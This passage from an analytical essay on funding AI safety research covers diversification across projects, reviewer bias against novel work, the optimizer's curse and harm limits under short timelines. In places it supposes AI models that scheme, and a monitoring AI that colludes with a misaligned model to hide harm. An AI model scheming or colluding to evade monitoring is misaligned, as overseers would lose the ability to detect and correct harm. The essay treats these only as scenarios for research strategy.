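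| Half on each | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Best division for that p | 5.5 | 5.3 | 6.5 |

Over the range from 0.1 to 0.6, the even split achieves at least 82% of the best possible value. Putting everything into A or everything into B could lose well over half of it, so the split is robust even though neither project is robust alone. Unlike project C in the two-scenario example, the even split is also the best choice at one of the probabilities, so it can't be dismissed as a compromise that no reasonable belief supports.

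Researchers who choose separately may end up far from this split. If a hundred researchers each have a credence in scheming of 0.35 and compare it with the break-even probability of 0.375, they will all join B, leaving nobody on A. But the first person to join A would add 1 if models scheme, while the hundredth person on B adds only about 0.03 if they don't. The break-even probability for that hundredth person is therefore about 0.03, not 0.375. Each researcher should ask what one more person would add to A or B, which depends on what the other ninety-nine are doing.

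The numbers overstate what one researcher can add to a project like A. A single researcher can rarely get such a project going, because it may need a team, access to the largest models and a lot of computing power. Returns often increase before they diminish, so a neglected area may need ten people to move at once. Everybody could also hear about the gap and move, leaving B empty instead. A large funder can prevent both problems more easily than a hundred individuals.

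Something like this may be happening in interpretability. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from a long-term effort to understand models fully to work that could affect safety now or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where experiments show whether the team is making progress. Each team has good reasons, and the need for better monitoring is urgent. But if every team makes the same choice, the long-term work loses people everywhere at once. Shah and colleagues recognise this kind of gap, saying that slower bets, such as applying formal methods to AI, are also worth funding even though they don't suit a company's main plan.

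Having many projects also protects a field less if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose ten projects each have a 30% chance of solving a problem. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. Suppose instead that all ten depend on a shared assumption that has a 60% chance of being true. If the assumption is true, each project independently has a 50% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 60%. An eleventh project of the same kind would add 0.03 percentage points. An unrelated project would add 4 points even if its own chance of success were only 10%.

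The two lines of defence in DeepMind's plan face the same problem. Say that training fails to produce an aligned model 20% of the time, and that monitoring misses the resulting harm 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, both defences fail 6% of the time. But if the monitor is another AI system that is misaligned for the same reason and hides the harm, both could fail nearly 20% of the time. Shah and colleagues say that any argument based on monitoring has to hold up against such collusion.

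Spreading effort in this way hedges against uncertainty about scheming, but not against cluelessness. Every project whose value lies in preventing an AI takeover depends on the assumption that preventing one is good in the long run. If that assumption is wrong, all these projects lose that value, however different their methods are. A funder who wanted to hedge against this would have to fund something outside AI safety, and DiGiovanni would say that the total effects of that work are just as hard to judge.

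Judging the field as a whole also makes sense only for projects whose failure wastes effort without doing damage. If project A finds nothing, project B is unaffected. But if somebody hands safety research to scheming models, as in project D, the success of the other projects may not undo the damage. A funder therefore doesn't need each project to help in every scenario, as long as somebody has checked each one for serious harm.

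## Whether robustness favours low-impact work

A funder who does insist that every project help in every scenario will choose project C, the security work. Projects A (detecting scheming) and B (training models to report their mistakes) fail this test because each achieves nothing in one of the two scenarios. The size of the gain doesn't affect the result, so A would still fail if it were worth 1,000 instead of 10 when models scheme, and C would still pass with its 3.

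This is half of the complaint that robustness leads people towards safe, low-impact work. The other half is that a project can pass tests of harmlessness by doing very little, and doing nothing passes all of them. Project D, which hands safety research over to AI models, loses 10 if they scheme, so it fails a test that tolerates a loss of 1. A version one twentieth the size would lose only 0.5 and pass, but it would gain only 0.45 if all went well.

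The complaint that robustness favours low-impact work doesn't apply to every sense of "robust". A project that is best across a whole range of probabilities can still be very bold. Minimax regret doesn't favour doing nothing either.

### Rules, reviewers and blame

Funders can end up with overly cautious projects even if their decision rule is sound. A person following a bad rule would still pick C, even when choosing alone and accountable to nobody.

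The trouble may instead come from requiring several people to agree. Suppose five reviewers must all approve a project, and each independently has a 70% chance of liking a bold one and a 95% chance of liking a modest one. The bold project would be approved 17% of the time and the modest one 77%. Averaging scores is less strict, but a project scoring 7, 7 and 7 still beats one scoring 10, 8 and 2, even though two of the three reviewers preferred the second. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out in *Choose Your Moments* that science agencies typically use a simple average and novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings.

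Or everyone may privately agree that the bold project is best, but nobody wants to be responsible for approving it. A grant officer has to explain to the board why a project backfired, but she will probably never hear about it if she turns down work that would have prevented a disaster.

The remedy depends on which of these applies. If an officer fears for her job, a better decision rule won't help her, and even job security won't be enough if four colleagues each have a veto.

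### Ten projects and one success

Caution does the most harm when a few projects produce nearly all the benefit. Suppose a funder supports ten bold projects, of which nine achieve nothing and one produces 100 units of benefit. Ten modest projects that reliably produce 3 units each would total only 30. If a cautious reviewer rejects two of the bold projects and both would have failed, the funder saves some money, but if one of them is the success, the whole programme achieves nothing. A reviewer who chose at random would make that mistake 20% of the time, but one who rejects whatever looks strangest may make it much more often.

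If each of ten projects has an independent 10% chance of producing a value of 100, together they are worth 100 in expectation, but there is a 35% chance that all of them fail. With thirty such projects, the chance of total failure is only 4%. A large foundation can therefore tolerate this risk more easily than a small one, and an officer whose career depends on ten grants has reason to be nervous even if she chose them well.

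Open Philanthropy argued for accepting such odds in 2016, an approach it called "hits-based giving". Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, wrote that it was open to supporting work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. In his example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

Karnofsky drew his evidence partly from history. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries that many people think started the Green Revolution, which may have saved more than a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He also argued that foundations are unusually well placed to take such risks because they don't need to make a profit or satisfy a wide public, so they can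 support ideas that take decades to produce results.

Open Philanthropy had practices that addressed each of the causes of timidity above. It did not require strong evidence or a high chance of success. It kept the number of decision makers small, because Karnofsky thought a compromise among many people would probably be defensible but was unlikely to be extraordinary. It also had staff settle the basic case for a grant before other staff wrote the public explanation, so that nobody would avoid a good grant because it was hard to explain. Karnofsky admitted that these practices carry a real risk of overconfidence.

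The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look, because people remember the risky grants that succeeded. The forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 for a study of how often such grants succeed. A similar study of AI safety grants would be more useful than another success story like the contraceptive pill.

Karnofsky also said that his examples concerned the size of the impact, not whether it was good. This caveat matters a lot for cluelessness, because the Green Revolution and the pill both changed how many people would exist, and that same effect is why Greaves could not say whether bed nets do more good than harm.

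### Evidence from science funding

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a biologist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but urged him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work.

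*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tells this story and then asks whether funders can make such gambles more common. The study covers 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995. Hughes usually funded its scientists for five years initially, was lenient at the first review, and let them change direction freely. NIH grants were typically shorter, paid for specific projects, and were hard to renew after a failure.

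The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and depended on grants from bodies such as the NIH. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes scientists, and compared how the two groups' output changed. On their preferred estimate, a Hughes appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers and about 97% more papers among the most-cited 1%. The Hughes scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment.

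The flops are useful evidence because, if Hughes had simply picked people who were about to do well, there would be no obvious reason for them to fail more often too. But Hughes did not choose its scientists at random, and it gave them generous budgets. They published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* suggests the effect may be too good to be true and questions whether a scheme for a small elite would work on a larger scale.

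The comparison also doesn't show that NIH reviewers penalize risk, since the two funders differ in so many ways. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, tested this more directly by looking at which of more than 100,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2015 were renewed. They measured risk in four ways, such as how far a scientist had moved from earlier work and how much the research stood out from the rest of the field. On all four measures, riskier grants were markedly less likely to be renewed. The penalty was larger for new investigators, who are also least able to survive losing a grant.

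Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They gave each of 142 researchers 15 proposals to score, drawn at random from 150. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. From the least novel proposal to the most novel, the expected score fell by about 2.7 points on a ten-point scale. Nearly all of this drop came from the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

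None of the three explanations for timidity fits this result very well. The reviewers worked alone, so they had no need to agree, and they were anonymous, so they had little blame to fear. They gave the very novel proposals lower marks but did not disagree about them more than about the others. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts misjudge ideas outside what they already know. They could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. The novelty result also rests on about a third of the reviews, those of proposals from inside the university.

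In another experiment, Gallo and Schmaling (*Peer review*, 2022) varied the risks and weaknesses in mock comments on a proposal. The risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than the strengths did. Giving risks more weight could be sensible if reviewers know more about what can go wrong than about what a success would be worth, but it would still put bold proposals at a disadvantage.

Novel work can also look unsuccessful for years after it is funded. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked citations to 1,056,936 papers published in 2001 for 14 years. They counted a paper as novel if it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the most-cited 1% in their field than comparable papers with no new combinations. But in the first three years, they were less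 likely to be among the most cited. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show a clear advantage.

That advantage is real but modest. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming a big hit, odds 40% higher raise that to about 1.4%, so a funder who backed novelty alone would still get very few big hits.

However, other evidence suggests that journals favour novel work. The University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022) describes a study of more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life sciences and physics. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. In an earlier version, *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, the acceptance rate at a leading journal was 18.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of manuscripts than for the least novel fifth,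 though a middle-ranking journal showed no preference. Funders could still be biased against novelty, because editors judge finished work and don't see projects that nobody funded.

The most useful lesson for alignment research is probably that funders should wait longer before judging a project. The Hughes scientists did not pull ahead until four or five years after their appointment. A funder who looks at citations after two or three years will tend to stop supporting unusual work just before it starts to look good.

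The effect sizes apply less well to alignment research. Citations measure influence on other scientists, and an alignment paper could become influential because it makes models more profitable. A failed biology project mostly wastes money, whereas an alignment method can fail by hiding the problem it was meant to fix, as the penalties on written reasoning did.

### Why the best-looking project often disappoints

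There is a good statistical reason to be suspicious of projects with enormous estimated gains. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and a funder's estimate of each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Although each estimate is right on average, the highest of the three averages 0.85. A funder who picks the project with the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

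James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The problem gets smaller when the projects' true values are far apart, because errors are less likely to change which one looks best. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, found that this still held after they corrected a mistake in their simulation.

The curse is worse when a funder compares well-measured projects with speculative ones. In a February 2026 post, *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities. Half were speculative, with estimation errors four times as large as the others' but true effects no better on average. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

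Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what you would have guessed before looking at the evidence. If that guess is zero, you multiply the estimate by

1 ÷ [1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²].

The first two rows below use titotal's spreads, with invented estimates. The last row changes one assumption.

| Project | Estimate | Spread of true values | Spread of errors | Multiply by | Corrected estimate |
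|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well measured | 150 | 100 | 50 | 0.8 | 120 |
| Speculative | 400 | 100 | 200 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Speculative, with more varied true values | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0.8 | 320 |

The two camps disagree mainly about the last two rows. People who favour hits-based giving think speculative projects differ enormously in value, so a high estimate is worth taking seriously. Sceptics think most of the variation in the estimates is error. The formula can't settle this, because nobody observes the true values. titotal also admits a badly chosen correction could make the estimates worse.

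Some funders make rougher corrections. GiveWell, for example, multiplies its estimate of the benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence that treated children later earn more comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment.

The curse is a reason to distrust poor estimates, not a reason to avoid projects that will probably fail. If you know that a project has a 10% chance of achieving 100, its expected value is 10, and that estimate needs no correction. The estimate for a modest project can also be badly wrong. Project C's value of 3 in both scenarios is itself an estimate, and it may be harder to make than an estimate of how well a detector works on test models.

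People disagree about how far this applies to AI safety. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that it might, since the value of AI safety research is far more uncertain than the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people. titotal (2026) later extended the argument to estimates of the risks themselves in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* One reply, in *Given the optimizer’s cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?*, objected that the model assumes a world with almost no high-probability threats, in which nobody updates on evidence.

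That objection seems fair for the danger from AI as a whole, which many people have studied at length. It is less reassuring for a funder with 200 applications, each with its own optimistic estimate of how much risk it would remove. Some of those estimates will be very high by chance, and the funder is most likely to choose the applications that made them.

### Limiting harm without demanding benefit everywhere

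Losses can be as skewed as gains. If each of the ten bold projects, worth 10 in expectation, also has a 1% chance of doing 2,000 worth of irreversible damage, its expected value falls by 20, to −10. Yet there is about a 90% chance that all ten will finish without any such damage, so a funder could have a good record while backing projects that do more harm than good in expectation.

Karnofsky allowed for this by recommending that we look at the worst plausible case as well as the best, and use the worst case to decide how cautious to be. This amounts to a limit on harm, a much weaker requirement than benefit in every scenario. The table applies both requirements to the funder's options, with a limit of 2 on losses.

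| Option | Payoff if models scheme | Payoff if they do not | Loses no more than 2 | Gains something in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | Yes | No |
| B | 0 | 6 | Yes | No |
| C | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| D | −10 | 9 | No | No |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

The harm limit excludes only D. The funder could still choose any other option, including doing nothing, so they still need to compare expected values. If the probability of scheming is 0.35, B is best, at 3.9. Requiring a gain in both cases leaves only C, at 3, which is not much worse. (A mixture of A and B would also beat C.) But this stricter test loses more value as the gains become more skewed. If A were worth 100 when models scheme, it would be worth 35 in expectation, and choosing C would give up about nine tenths of that.

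A harm limit can go wrong too. If it applies to each grant separately, a funder could split project D into ten grants that each lose only 1, and approve them all. The limit therefore has to cover the whole programme. It also has to leave out far-fetched harms, or it would rule out every project.

DiGiovanni would add that nobody can show a project stays within any harm limit once all its effects on the future count. If so, a harm limit does not solve the problem of cluelessness, though it can still help a funder with a local goal.

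Broadly useful work doesn't have to be modest. Capecchi's method was unlikely to succeed, but there was little doubt that it would help if it did. Once it worked, scientists could use it to study thousands of genes and test treatments for many diseases. A reliable way to read a model's hidden reasoning might be similar, since developers would want it whether or not models scheme. Anthropic's training on advice to users, which helped well beyond the blackmail tests, is another example. A funder who wants robustness could therefore ask whether a project would be useful in many scenarios *if it succeeded*, and assess its chance of success separately.

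### When there is little time

Short timelines, in which very powerful AI arrives soon, weaken the case for slow bets. Suppose a bold project takes five years and has a 10% chance of producing 100 units of value, while a modest one produces 3 units within a year. Suppose also that the bold project's results will come too late to matter if powerful AI arrives before it ends, which has probability q. The bold project then has an expected value of 10 × (1 − q), which exceeds 3 only if q is below 0.7. Someone who puts q at 0.8 would value it at only 2, and would find the Hughes model much less attractive because its advantage took four or five years to appear.

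This is a reason to prefer fast projects, not small ones. A one-year project with a 10% chance of producing 100 units of progress still has an expected value of 10 units. Small gains may also be useless if safety depends on reaching some threshold in time. If avoiding a catastrophe takes 50 units, ten modest projects that produce 30 units in total are certain to fail, while ten bold projects with a 10% chance of 100 units each have a 65% chance of at least one success, which would be enough.

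With ten years instead of five, the funder could run a second round of ten bold projects and raise that chance to 88%, perhaps higher if people learned from the first round. The funder would also have time to notice a harmful project and repair the damage. If powerful AI may arrive in two years, a funder has good reason to set a stricter limit on harm, even while accepting a higher risk of achieving nothing.
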